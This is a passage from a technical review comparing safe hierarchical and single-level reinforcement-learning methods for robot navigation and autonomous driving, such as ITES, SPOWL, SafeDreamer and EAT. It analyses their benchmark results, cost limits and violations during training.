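SPOWL then checks the planned action again, and uses it only if the critics rate it at least as high for reward as the policy's action, and no higher for cost. Otherwise the robot follows the policy. The comparison uses the robot's current state and no imagined steps, so accumulated prediction error can't distort it. But the critics can be wrong about unfamiliar actions, and the planner has searched for actions that those same critics rate highly. Over 60% of the robot's actions came from the planner. Planning alone did well with simple robots, the policy alone did better early in training with the four-legged Doggo, and switching between them did best overall.

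The table gives average reward and cost per episode after 5 million steps. SPOWL builds on the planner TD-MPC2, which has no safety component.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Point robot, harder course | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 |
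| Point robot, pressing buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Car | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Doggo | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 |
| Ant | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 |

Safety reduced SPOWL's reward by 10% or less on the easier course and with the car, by half on the harder course, and by more than two thirds in the button task. SafeDreamer often had a cost near zero because it achieved very little. The comparison with SafeDreamer is not entirely fair, since Latyshev and colleagues gave every method sensor readings, while SafeDreamer's main results come from images. They also report that SafeDreamer couldn't begin collecting data with the ant, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's can end sooner. Its ant score therefore reflects this technical mismatch more than a difference in safety.

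The final costs don't include violations during training. On the easier course, SPOWL incurred a cost on 1.33% of its training steps, or about 66,500 of the 5 million. TD-MPC2 incurred a cost on nearly four times as many steps. Latyshev and colleagues list early violations as a limitation to address in future work.

### How much pessimism helps

SPOWL predicts danger with an ensemble of cost critics and combines their predictions into a single number whenever it updates them. Latyshev and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Using the lowest prediction underestimated cost and led to dangerous behaviour, using the highest overestimated cost and produced worse solutions, and using the average avoided both problems.

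The results were more mixed for the cost estimate used to train the policy. In some tasks, training with the highest prediction made the agent safer than training with the average, but on the harder course and in the box-pushing task, it lowered reward without making the agent safer. The final method uses the average of five critics.

SPOWL's planner, however, uses the highest prediction from a separate ensemble of cost models for the immediate cost of each imagined step. The two choices are consistent because a pessimistic value for one step's cost doesn't spread the way a critic's overestimate can. Each critic learns partly from its own estimate of the next state, so a small overestimate feeds into the next update and can keep growing.

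Thomas and colleagues likewise found the worst case too cautious for training a critic. But neither result supports ITES's method, because ITES averages the predicted positions before it calculates any risk. In the two-hazard example, even averaging eight separate risk scores would have revealed the danger.

### Why short legs help, and what they leave out

An imagined rollout gets worse with length because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose every step adds a new error of ε and magnifies the existing error by a factor *g*. After *n* steps the total is

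$$e_n=\varepsilon\,\frac{g^n-1}{g-1}$$

With ε = 1 centimetre and *g* = 1.1, the error is 3 centimetres after 3 steps, 16 centimetres after 10 steps and 51 centimetres after 19. After 50 steps it is over 11 metres, and the rollout is useless. In a version of ITES without subgoals, Gorbov and colleagues had to stop at 10 imagined steps because longer rollouts made the world model diverge.

The methods in this section all keep their rollouts short, and something else has to account for the cost that comes later.

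| Method | Longest rollout | Later cost | Several predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 19 steps (ant maze), 9 (Safety Gym) | High-level cost critic | Averages predicted states |
| SMBPO | 10 steps | Critic trained with the penalty | Picks one network per step |
| SafeDreamer | 15 steps | Cost critic, except in the simplest planner | Has a single latent model |
| SPOWL | 3 steps | Cost critics | Takes the highest immediate cost and the average critic |

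A hierarchy isn't necessary to keep errors from building up over an episode, because a planner that replans at every step also starts each rollout from a real observation. The advantage of a subgoal is that it gives the rollout a natural endpoint. The low-level policy's task ends after 20 steps, when the high-level policy decides what to do next, so a 19-step rollout covers nearly all of it. In a single-level agent, the same rollout covers a small and arbitrary part of a 500-step task.

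Even 19 steps may be too many for the ant, because its legs keep making and breaking contact with the floor, which is hard to predict. Gorbov and colleagues report the world model's training loss but not how far the imagined ant is from the real one after 19 steps. That measurement would show whether the later part of a rollout contains any useful information about the danger strip.

Experiments with a hierarchical agent that had no safety constraints suggest that very short rollouts are the most valuable. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes GCMR, a method that gives such an agent a world model and uses the model in three ways.

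The longest rollouts are used to relabel old subgoals. HIRO relabels by testing the current low-level policy in the states that the old policy visited, whereas GCMR uses its model to predict where the current policy would have gone. To limit the error, GCMR blends each predicted state with the recorded one, and the prediction's weight rises from zero at the first state to 40% ten steps later. Even so, relabelling had little effect, and Wang and colleagues suspect that accumulated error is the reason. Without a rule that moves each subgoal only part of the way to its relabelled value, GCMR's relabelling did worse than HIRO's early in training.

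A single imagined step was more useful. GCMR predicts the state after the low-level policy's next action and scores it with the high-level critic, which estimates reward over the rest of the task. The low-level policy then learns to choose movements that help reach the final goal as well as the current subgoal. This clearly improved success rates in plots averaged over five runs. The effect was stronger for a ball that moves far in one step than for an ant that moves only a little.

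GCMR also uses the world model to limit how steeply the low-level critic may change with the action. With *N* numbers in an action, the slope of the critic should not exceed

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\,L_r}{1-\gamma}$$

where *L_r* is the steepest change in the internal reward that the world model predicts for a small change in the action. Training penalises anything steeper, which improved final performance. This addresses the problem that a critic can make accurate predictions and still have misleading slopes. It wouldn't work directly for a 0/1 cost, which has no finite steepest slope, but a designer could apply it to the score of a trained classifier.

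The one-step technique could fill a gap in ITES. The imagined rollouts in ITES follow the current subgoal and check only whether the ant's position is safe, so they miss cases where the ant arrives too fast to turn toward the next subgoal. Scoring one predicted step with the high-level cost critic *Q_c^h* would give the low-level policy an estimate of the cost in later legs without a longer rollout. Nobody has reported trying this, and the critic would need to be accurate over very small distances because the ant moves so little in one step.

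Short legs also don't correct errors that the world model repeats. Each leg starts from the ant's real position, which removes the error accumulated during the last rollout, but the ant still uses the same model. If the model always predicts tighter turns than the ant really makes, the policy will learn to pass too close to the wall in every leg. One extra step in the danger strip per leg would use up the whole cost limit.

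## Do hierarchical agents outperform single-level ones under the same cost limit?

A hierarchical agent has more parts that can fail than a single-level one, so its added complexity is justified only if it performs better under the same cost limit. Gorbov and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, testing ITES against seven single-level methods.

Their two hardest tasks are the ant mazes with C-shaped and W-shaped walls. In a third task, SafePusher, a seven-joint robot arm must push a cylinder to a target. The agent observes the arm, the cylinder and the target, and each step the cylinder spends in a hazardous area adds a cost of 1. Each episode lasts 100 steps and has a cost limit of 25.

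Gorbov and colleagues call these three tasks long-horizon, mainly because the robots are hard to control. But SafePusher has room for only five subgoals of 20 steps each, or 100 steps in total, while a good policy takes 100 to 200 steps per goal on the Safety Gym tasks they call short-horizon. A better score on the "long-horizon" tasks may therefore come from easier control as much as from better long-range planning.

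Most of the single-level methods are standard algorithms with a constraint added. TD3-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian use a Lagrange multiplier, while CUP and FOCOPS approximate the effect of each policy update on cost. TD3L/R is TD3-Lagrangian with a curriculum, which gives the agent intermediate targets after it fails. The table shows the success rate and mean cost after training, averaged over five random seeds.

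| Method | C maze, limit 25 | W maze, limit 200 | SafePusher, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88% / 15.2 ± 17.3 | 35% / 183 ± 16.5 | 42% / 12.8 ± 0.9 |
| TD3L/R | 38% / 83.6 ± 37.2 | 5% / 154 ± 13.5 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20% / 41.2 ± 1.1 | 0% / 105 ± 20.1 | 0% / 51.3 ± 1.3 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 13% / 133.5 ± 184.4 | 0% / 128.7 ± 210 | 5% / 54.7 ± 3.2 |
| FOCOPS | 0% / 19.4 ± 50.9 | 0% / 141 ± 26 | 0% / 55.8 ± 1.7 |
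| CUP | 0% / 6.8 ± 22.4 | 0% / 103.5 ± 21.5 | 1% / 46.1 ± 0.4 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% / 13 ± 18.1 | 0% / 216.3 ± 199 | 0% / 6.7 ± 2.7 |

ITES has by far the highest success rate in every column, and its mean cost is always within the limit. In the C maze and SafePusher, the single-level methods with a mean cost within the limit never succeeded. In the W maze, the best of them succeeded 5% of the time. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five seeds.

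### The robot that stands still

CUP had a lower mean cost than ITES in the C maze, but CUP never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues say that CUP, FOCOPS and SafeDreamer had low costs there mainly because the ant stayed where it was. An ant that starts on safe ground and never moves has a cost of zero, so it satisfies any cost limit.

Huang and colleagues describe standing still as a trivial way to satisfy the constraint in Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, where robots also start in a safe place. They add that many algorithms still need a lot of training to reach zero cost. They rank any agent within the limit above any agent that exceeds it, and rank those within it by reward. A motionless ant therefore beats one that reaches the goal 90% of the time at a mean cost of 26. This ranking makes sense if the limit is a hard requirement, but it makes a table of costs nearly useless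 without the rewards.

Gorbov and colleagues attribute the single-level agents' failures to the straight-line distance reward, which makes each step of a detour around the wall look worse than staying put. TD3-Lagrangian's mean cost of 133.5 in the C maze suggests that the ant instead heads for the goal and gets stuck against the wall, inside the strip.

In the W maze, even CUP, which had the lowest mean cost (103.5), had its ant in the danger strip for about a fifth of each episode, so standing still doesn't explain the results there either. In SafePusher, four of the five single-level methods left the cylinder in the hazardous area for about half of the episode. Unless the cylinder starts there, the arm must have pushed it in.

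Gorbov and colleagues don't report how close each robot came to its goal, or the cost of a deliberately motionless robot. Either would separate these failures, the second by showing how safe an agent is when it does nothing.

### Did every seed stay within the limit?

The preprint's abstract says that ITES was "consistently meeting the prescribed safety budget across seeds". The C maze result, 15.2 ± 17.3, doesn't support this. Gorbov and colleagues don't define the second number in the table, but if it is the standard deviation between seeds, at least one seed must have exceeded the limit of 25. Cost can't be negative, so if all five seeds had mean costs between 0 and 25 and averaged 15.2, their standard deviation could be at most

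$$\sqrt{\tfrac{5}{4}\times 15.2\times(25-15.2)}\approx 13.6$$

The number may instead describe the spread between individual episodes. For CUP it can't be the spread between seeds, because five non-negative costs with a mean of 6.8 have a standard deviation of at most 15.2, and the table gives 22.4. The FOCOPS figure is also too large to be the spread between seeds. If the ITES figure also refers to episodes, then some episodes exceeded 25, which a CMDP allows, and the table gives no information about individual seeds.

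Gorbov and colleagues make a more modest claim in the abstract of the journal version, published in August 2026. They say only that mean episodic costs stayed below the limits, which fits the table. They also say that ITES had a substantially higher constraint-compliant success rate on the long-horizon tasks, but they give no figures in the abstract.

A constraint-compliant success normally means an episode in which the agent reaches the goal and stays within the cost limit. This is a better measure than separate averages because a motionless robot and a reckless one both score zero. The rate of compliant success can't be calculated from those averages. With a mean cost of 15.2, as many as 58% of the episodes in the C maze could have had a cost of 26 or more. Compliant success could be as low as 30% if those episodes were also successes, or 88% if every success was within the limit.

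### A generous limit in the W maze

The W maze result is weaker than it first appears in the table. ITES reached the goal in about one episode in three, and its mean cost was higher than that of all six single-level methods except SafeDreamer, which exceeded the limit.

ITES stayed within the cost limit because the limit was 200, eight times the limit in the C maze for episodes of the same length. Gorbov and colleagues don't explain this choice. The mean cost of 183 plus the reported spread of 16.5 is 199.5, just under the limit. ITES as trained would have exceeded a limit of 150, although retraining it for that limit might have produced a more careful agent.

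Testing ITES at several cost limits, as Lu and colleagues did with CoSHRL, would show how much success the agent gives up for each reduction in cost. Results at a single limit can't show whether ITES would still be ahead under a strict one. If every safe route through the W maze is too hard for the ant, ITES might also stand still under a strict limit.

The tests also used the training maze, where the cost model can memorise the danger strip. The comparison is still fair, because the single-level agents could memorise the maze too. But a high score there doesn't show that ITES could find a safe route through a new maze.

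### Smaller gains in Safety Gym

In the Safety Gym tasks, a robot detects hazards with 16 distance readings, and each action is only two numbers. PointGoal1 uses a simple point robot, and CarGoal1 uses a car with two driven wheels. A third version of the task gives the point robot a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches and nothing for getting closer. The table gives mean reward and mean cost under a cost limit of 40.

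| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointGoal1, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 19.6 / 32.8 | 18.3 / 21.7 | 8.6 / 33.5 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 / 33.7 | 15.2 / 31.7 | 7.6 / 22.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 / 25.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 6.9 / 32.6 |
| CUP | 14.4 / 19.0 | 6.1 / 36.1 | 1.8 / 12.9 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 15.8 / 56.2 | 8.2 / 53.7 | 0.1 / 64.7 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 / 10.3 | 6.6 / 0 | 0.5 / 3.2 |
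| MBPPOL | – | – | 6.2 / 34.1 |

ITES again has the highest reward in every column, but the margins are much smaller. Compared with FOCOPS, the best single-level method within the limit, ITES earned 31% more reward with the point robot and 20% more with the car. FOCOPS's rewards also varied widely, with a spread of 9 around 15.0 in PointGoal1 and nearly 11 around 15.2 in CarGoal1.

On the sparse task, ITES reached only one more goal per episode than FOCOPS, and its cost was almost 50% higher. This task should suit a hierarchical agent best, since subgoals give the low-level policy a reward for progress when the task doesn't. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian both learned the task, although Gorbov and colleagues say that simple single-level algorithms can't, and give CUP and TD3-Lagrangian as examples. MBPPOL, which trains PPO-Lagrangian in a learned world model, also learned it, but it was given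 the true obstacle positions.

According to Huang and colleagues, the conventional cost limit for these tasks is 25. ITES's mean cost is above that in both versions of PointGoal1. It was trained with a limit of 40, and nothing in training pushed its cost below that, so these results don't show that it would fail under a limit of 25. But its lead in reward over CUP and SafeDreamer in PointGoal1 comes partly from using more of the allowed cost than they did.

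The table lists the same mean cost in CarGoal1 for ITES and PPO-Lagrangian, 21.72, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. The match could also be a coincidence, and it doesn't affect which method earned more reward.

### Was SafeDreamer held to the same limit?

SafeDreamer is reputed to be the strongest single-level method in the comparison, and its results depend heavily on its training cost limit. Huang and colleagues usually set that limit to 2 or 0. In PointGoal1, they found that a lower limit brought the cost closer to zero but tended to reduce the reward. When they compared SafeDreamer with other methods, they lowered the other methods' limits to 2 as well.

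Gorbov and colleagues describe SafeDreamer's behaviour in CarGoal1 as too conservative for a task that permits a cost of 40, but they don't say which limit they gave it. If they kept its usual settings, it was aiming for a cost near zero while ITES was allowed 40. Its actual cost was 0, which is what those settings are meant to produce, so its caution may reflect the limit it was given.

SafeDreamer does much better in its own paper. Huang and colleagues report that in PointGoal1 with camera images, it matched the reward of DreamerV3, the unconstrained method it builds on, at nearly zero cost. In a car-racing game where each step with a skidding wheel has a cost of 1, SafeDreamer scored 763 with a mean cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 scored 775 with a mean cost of 580. The loss of reward was proportionally larger on a simulated Formula One track, where SafeDreamer's reward was 25.3 with a cost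 of 0.43, and DreamerV3's was 32.2 with a cost of 56.4.

None of these tasks involves walking an ant around a wall, so the results don't contradict SafeDreamer's failure in the mazes. They do show that a single-level agent can keep its cost near zero without standing still. Huang and colleagues also changed the representation of the robot's state to make it easier for the world model to learn, which may be another reason for the difference in PointGoal1.

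### A single-level method missing from the comparison

The most awkward comparison for ITES is with SPOWL, a single-level method from the same team that switches between a planner and a policy. The ITES experiments don't include SPOWL.

The two papers give identical SafeDreamer scores for the point robot and the car, 12.0 / 10.3 and 6.6 / 0, so they probably used the same runs and tasks. On the point robot's easier course, SPOWL earned a reward of 26.9 at a cost of 1.5, while ITES earned 19.6 at a cost of 32.8. With the car, SPOWL earned 31.3 at a cost of 1.0, and ITES earned 18.3 at a cost of 21.7.

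These figures come from separate papers, and the agents may have trained for different numbers of steps. Even so, SPOWL's lead is large and holds for both reward and cost. If the scores are comparable, they refute the ITES paper's claim that its method outperforms existing safe reinforcement learning methods on the short-horizon tasks. SPOWL hasn't been tried in the mazes, where the case for a hierarchy is strongest.

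### What the hierarchy contributes

ITES has an adjacency network, a safety classifier and a world model as well as a hierarchy, so comparing it with a single-level method doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Gorbov and colleagues therefore also compared it with two other hierarchical agents: HRAC, which ignores cost, and HRAC-LAG, which adds a Lagrange multiplier.

In the C maze, all three hierarchical agents reached the goal about 90% of the time. The high success rate therefore comes from HRAC's subgoals, and the safety components mainly reduce the cost. If the 42% reduction Gorbov and colleagues report refers to the final cost, HRAC-LAG's mean was about 26, just over the limit, which would make this simpler hierarchical agent a close competitor. The noisy cost estimates they blame come from a low-level critic, but they describe HRAC-LAG's multiplier as part of the high-level policy,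 so it is unclear how they trained the low-level policy.

In SafePusher, ITES had an 18% higher success rate than HRAC, so safety training may have helped with the task. Gorbov and colleagues suggest that the cost acted as an extra reward signal. Keeping the cylinder out of the hazardous area may also keep it on a useful path to the target. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, ITES had a lower cost than HRAC-LAG and a similar success rate.

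The other experiments remove one part of ITES at a time and report the results as training curves:

- **Safety at only one level (C maze).** The high-level safety terms reduced cost substantially. Adding low-level safety reduced it further and made it less variable.
- **No high-level policy (PointGoal1).** This version trained a single TD3 policy with imagined rollouts of up to 10 steps. Its cost was much higher than that of ITES.
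- **No high-level cost critic (PointGoal1).** Gorbov and colleagues plot this comparison without discussing the result.

The first experiment supports the basic design, in which the agent chooses safe subgoals and also travels to them safely. The second is the closest to a direct test of hierarchy, but it has two problems. The single policy could not account for costs more than 10 steps ahead, whereas ITES had a high-level cost critic that estimated costs to the end of the episode. Giving the single policy a similar critic would have made the test fairer. The experiment also used a task that Gorbov and colleagues consider simple enough for a single-level agent, and no experiment removed the high-level policy in the ant maze, where it should matter most.

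A reward based on travel distance instead of straight-line distance might also help a single-level agent in the maze. The TD3L/R results suggest this, since TD3-Lagrangian's success rate in the C maze rose from 13% to 38% when it was given intermediate targets after failures, although its cost stayed well over the limit. Some of the benefit of subgoals may therefore not require a second policy.

The amount of training data may be another factor. CUP, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian learn only from fresh experience, while ITES reuses stored experience many times. Training in the C maze appears to have lasted about 2.5 million steps, compared with 96 million for Gronauer's four-legged robot. If the single-level methods had only 2.5 million steps to learn the maze, they may have needed more training as well as a better design.

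As in the ant maze, ITES trained faster than SafeDreamer in Safety Gym, taking 12 hours instead of 34 for the same number of steps. The speedup comes from its small world model, so a single-level agent with a similarly small model might have the same advantage.

### Evidence from other hierarchical methods

Gorbov and colleagues say they built HRAC-LAG because the literature had no other fully trainable method that combined hierarchy with safety. But HiLiTE (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023), CoSHRL and SPEIS were already available. The ITES preprint neither cites nor tests any of the three, even though SPEIS came from an overlapping team. Its only comparison with an earlier safe hierarchical method is with Safe HIRO on CarRun.

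HiLiTE would have been a useful baseline in the C maze. It needs a small set of subgoals to choose from, and a designer could place a few around the wall. A comparison with CoSHRL would have tested whether a planner that adds up predicted costs does better than a policy trained with a multiplier. Without these comparisons, ITES's results show an advantage over HRAC-LAG and the chosen single-level methods, but not which kind of safe hierarchy works best.

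The earlier methods support the broader pattern. In their own tests, HiLiTE, CoSHRL and SPEIS all reached goals in tasks where constrained single-level agents tended to stall or exceed the limit. HiLiTE and CoSHRL come from a different research group and choose subgoals in different ways, which makes the pattern more convincing than repeated tests of one design would. But their agents also had advantages that the single-level ones lacked, such as hand-placed subgoals or a planner.

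SG-Safe, a newer method from Gorbov and Panov, shows a similar gap. It had an 87% success rate and a 3% collision rate on Safety Gym, compared with 40% and 5% for the best safe method trained end to end. In simulated vehicle navigation, it succeeded 90% of the time, while no single-policy method exceeded 36%. Two of ITES's three authors built SG-Safe, so its results aren't an independent check.

No one appears to have independently replicated ITES yet. Its code is public, so another group could run it with more seeds, report compliant success, and add SPOWL and HiLiTE to the comparison.

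### Violations during training

All the costs in the tables come from trained agents. An agent that meets its limit after training may still have spent hours in the danger strip while learning. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could damage itself or injure someone.

ITES can't avoid violations during training, because its classifier learns from them, starting with those from the random warm-up. Gorbov and colleagues present their work as a solution to safe exploration, which usually means staying safe while learning. ITES addresses a weaker version of that problem, in which the agent commits fewer violations as it learns.

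The relevant measure is the cost rate, which divides all the cost incurred so far in training by the number of steps taken:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t$$

Here *T* is the total number of training steps. In the C maze, a limit of 25 per 500-step episode is a cost rate of 0.05, so a higher rate means that the average training episode exceeded the limit. The limits for SafePusher and the W maze correspond to rates of 0.25 and 0.4. Even at a rate of 0.05, an agent would spend 125,000 of 2.5 million training steps in the danger strip.

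Gorbov and colleagues plot the cost rate but don't give final values. They report that in the C maze, the high-level safety terms lowered the cost rate substantially, and adding low-level safety improved safety further. This is evidence that ITES learns with fewer violations than versions with less protection, but it doesn't show that ITES stayed within the limit while learning.

The cost rate can also obscure the timing of violations. Suppose an ant has a rate of 0.2 for the first 500,000 steps and 0.01 for the next two million. Its overall rate is 0.048, just under the rate that corresponds to the cost limit, even though its rate was four times that level for the first fifth of training. A designer who planned to train on a real robot would need to see the cost rate for early training separately, including the random steps at the start.

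Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer behaved safely from the beginning of training, but it too learns about costs from experience. They note that it has to learn each task from scratch, which takes considerable resources, and suggest first training the world model on recorded data from many tasks. Similar pretraining could give ITES a classifier that recognises some hazards before the robot moves. This would work best where sensors show what a hazard looks like, so it would do little for the ant in the maze.

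## How do the methods cope with traffic, moving obstacles and changing surroundings?

The danger strip in the ant maze never moves, so a place that was safe when the high-level policy chose it is still safe when the ant arrives. But cars and pedestrians keep moving after the choice. The ITES cost model rates a subgoal from the obstacles that Gorbov and colleagues' agent observes when the subgoal is chosen, and the agent may need 20 steps to get there, so the rating may be out of date when it arrives.

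### A gap that closes in two seconds

A car travelling at 15 metres per second is preparing to change lanes. In the next lane, two cars moving at the same speed have a 30-metre gap between them. The car changing lanes is 5 metres long, so in the middle of the gap it would have 12.5 metres clear in front and behind. Its high-level policy picks the middle of the gap as the subgoal and will choose again in two seconds.

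Just after the choice, the driver behind the gap accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. After a time *T*, that car is ahead of its expected position by

$$\Delta=\tfrac12\,a\,T^2$$

At the next decision, two seconds later, the other car has gained 6 metres. Only 6.5 metres remain behind the merging car, and the other car is approaching at 6 metres per second and still accelerating, so they will touch in about 0.9 seconds unless someone reacts. Doubling the decision interval quadruples the possible error, so with an interval of only half a second, the other car would have gained less than 0.4 metres and the policy could still have cancelled the manoeuvre. With an interval of four seconds, the cars would have collided after 2.9 seconds, before the next decision.

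A low-level safety layer could brake in time, but it can't pick another gap. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, likewise says that when the current subtask no longer fits the situation, the robot has to revise the plan rather than just adjust its next movement.

Choosing a new subgoal at every step would remove the delay, but the agent would lose most of the benefit of the hierarchy. A better remedy depends on whether the agent can predict the change. If the car behind had been 3 metres per second faster from the start, an agent that observes speeds could have worked out where the gap would be and when to enter it. The agent could not have predicted the sudden acceleration, so it has to detect it when it happens and drop the subgoal.

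### Subgoals with an arrival time

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) deals with predictable movement. In its method, HiTS, the high-level policy sets a target state and the number of steps after which the agent should be there. The low-level policy receives the target and the steps remaining, and earns a reward of 1 only if the agent is close to the target when the countdown reaches zero, so an agent that arrives early has to wait.

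The arrival time also makes training more stable. Most low-level policies learn to reach subgoals as fast as they can, so they arrive earlier as training goes on. This is harmless in a maze. But if the agent has to step onto a moving platform that arrives after 40 steps, a slow policy may catch it early in training, while a better-trained one reaches the edge after 20 steps, before the platform is there. The high-level policy then has to learn its subgoals again. With a fixed arrival time, the platform is in the same place when the agent reaches the edge, however skilled the low-level policy has become.

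Gürtler and colleagues prove that the high-level policy in HiTS learns from data whose distribution doesn't shift as the low-level policy improves. The proof requires HiTS to relabel each missed target with the state the agent actually reached, and assumes that the rest of the world moves independently of the agent. They call this assumption restrictive, but argue that brief contacts, such as a racket hitting a ball, do little harm because the high-level policy can time a subgoal to coincide with the contact. This argument applies less well to traffic, because a driver may respond to a merging car throughout the manoeuvre.

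They compared HiTS with HAC, a hierarchical method that rewards fast arrival, and with single-level SAC:

- In Platforms, the agent must set a platform moving at the right moment so that it can ride on it later. HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time and HAC about 40%, while SAC made no progress.
- In Drawbridge, a ship that can't brake must unfurl its sails early enough to pass as soon as the bridge opens, but not so early that it hits the bridge. HiTS learned the timing. SAC set sail immediately, and HAC did even worse than SAC.
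- In Tennis2D, a robot arm returns a ball to a target area. HiTS reached about 40% success within 20 million steps. HAC returned a few balls at first, then got worse as its low-level policy became too fast.

Adding a target time to HAC's subgoals made HAC perform worse in the Platforms task, because the agent kept pursuing subgoals whose time had already passed. HiTS avoids this by setting a new subgoal when the time runs out, whether or not the agent has reached the old one.

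The success rates in Platforms and Tennis2D varied widely between training runs, and none of the tests had a safety cost. A ship that hits the drawbridge only loses momentum and arrives late. HiTS also can't help the merging car when the driver behind it accelerates, because the low-level policy stays in control until the countdown ends.

### Dropping a subgoal on the way

Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, extended HiTS so that the high-level policy checks its subgoal at every step. Their method, EAT, compares the current subgoal with the one the policy would choose now. The policy normally adds random variation to its choices in order to explore. EAT reuses the variation from the current subgoal, so that a difference between the two subgoals reflects a change in the situation rather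 than a new random draw.

One version of EAT compares predicted rewards. It replaces the current subgoal *g* with the new proposal *g′* if

$$Q(s,g')-Q(s,g)>\alpha\,\delta$$

where δ is a running estimate of how much the predictions usually vary and α is 0.5. The threshold prevents the agent from switching back and forth over tiny differences.

The other version compares movements. Let *v* be the average velocity needed to reach the current subgoal on time and *v′* the velocity needed for the proposal. EAT switches if

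$$\lVert v'-v\rVert>\alpha\,\frac{\lVert v'\rVert+\lVert v\rVert}{2}$$

with α = 1. At equal speeds, this means the agent switches only if the new direction differs by more than 60 degrees. If the direction stays the same, one speed must be more than three times the other. A proposal to slow from 15 to 10 metres per second would therefore not end the subgoal, although in traffic that difference could decide whether two cars collide. A driving agent would need a much lower threshold.

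Bortkiewicz and colleagues also changed how the high-level policy discounts the future, which matters for safety. Hierarchical agents often discount once per subgoal. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 100 steps away then has a weight of 0.95 if the agent reaches it in five subgoals, but 0.61 if it uses 50. A policy that controls how long its subgoals last can make the disaster count for less by choosing many short ones, without avoiding it. EAT discounts once per step, so the weight is 0.37 in both cases. A high-level cost critic with subgoals of varying length would need the same correction.

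The team tested EAT in seven environments, two of which included random events. In one, a drawbridge opened after 400, 500 or 600 steps. In the other, a moving platform had a 0.5% chance of freezing at each step and could freeze at most twice. According to the plots, both versions of EAT had considerably higher success rates than HiTS in these two environments. EAT beat HiTS in four of the seven environments overall.

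The timing of the switches suggests that EAT was responding to the events. In the drawbridge task, many switches came within 100 steps of the bridge starting to open, and the ship can't pass until 63 steps after the bridge starts to open. When a platform froze, the switches were more spread out, probably because a frozen platform doesn't always make the current subgoal useless immediately.

EAT switches subgoals based only on reward or movement, so the agent will keep a subgoal that has become dangerous if its expected reward is still high. Adding a cost critic's prediction to the switching rule would be a natural change, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues didn't test this.

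### Short subgoals in a moving crowd

*OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026) keeps each subgoal for at most 0.4 seconds. A simulated wheeled robot with a top speed of about 1 metre per second moves among static and moving obstacles. Its low-level controller plans 1.5 seconds ahead at every step, using barrier constraints like those in HMARL-CBF, and assumes that each obstacle will keep its current velocity.

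If the controller can't find an acceptable plan, it tries a simpler one, and if that also fails, the robot brakes. OASIS records whether the controller failed to find an acceptable plan during the last subgoal and gives the high-level policy this information for choosing the next one, so the policy can learn to pick an easier subgoal after a failure.

In 500 test episodes across five scenes, OASIS reached the goal 77.4% of the time. The same agent without the failure signal succeeded 70.6% of the time, and OASIS was ahead by 5 to 8 percentage points in each of three training runs. In the densest scene, with four static and seven moving obstacles, the signal raised success from 39% to 56%. When all the obstacles were static, subgoals didn't help. A controller that steered straight for the final goal succeeded every time, compared with 98% for OASIS.

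Even so, 19.2% of the episodes ended in a collision or with the robot leaving the permitted area, so an interval of 0.4 seconds does not guarantee safety. The failure signal arrives only after the controller has had trouble, and the controller may violate most of its barrier constraints at a penalty. The constant-velocity assumption fails whenever an obstacle turns. The obstacles also move independently of the robot, so they never make way for it.

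### Comparing manoeuvres before choosing one

Driving agents often replace free subgoals with a short list of manoeuvres. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found this design in seven hierarchical studies that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The high-level policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the lane or changing lanes, and a separate controller sets the steering, throttle and brakes.

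*Imagination-Augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Jung and Seo, 2023) introduces IAHRL, which gives the high-level policy a preview of the path the car would follow for each manoeuvre before the policy chooses one. A hand-designed planner, rather than a learned policy, produces these paths. For each manoeuvre, it generates many smooth candidate curves and picks the one with the lowest penalty for jerky motion, slow progress and distance from the centre of the lane. When following another car, it aims for a gap that grows with the speed of the car ahead.

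At intersections and roundabouts, the high-level policy in effect decides whether to go or wait, by choosing between a path with a target speed above 5 km/h and one with a target speed below it. For lane changes, it can also choose a path into the target lane. The policy receives these paths along with the predicted paths of nearby vehicles. An attention mechanism, a network component that learns how much weight to give each input, relates each possible path to the other vehicles' paths. A distant car whose path will cross the agent's can therefore get more weight than a close one that is driving away.

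Lee and colleagues tested IAHRL in CARLA on three kinds of intersection, a roundabout and a lane change. The surrounding vehicles ignored traffic lights. One comparison method, H-CtRL, used the same planner but based its choices on other vehicles' current positions, speeds and headings, without predicted paths. Another also used the planner but picked a manoeuvre at random every 30 steps. The table gives success and collision rates in per cent over 100 episodes.

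| Task | IAHRL | H-CtRL | Random manoeuvres | CARLA's built-in agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way intersection | 96 / 3 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 84 / 16 |
| Four-way intersection | 95 / 5 | 89 / 10 | 79 / 21 | 41 / 48 |
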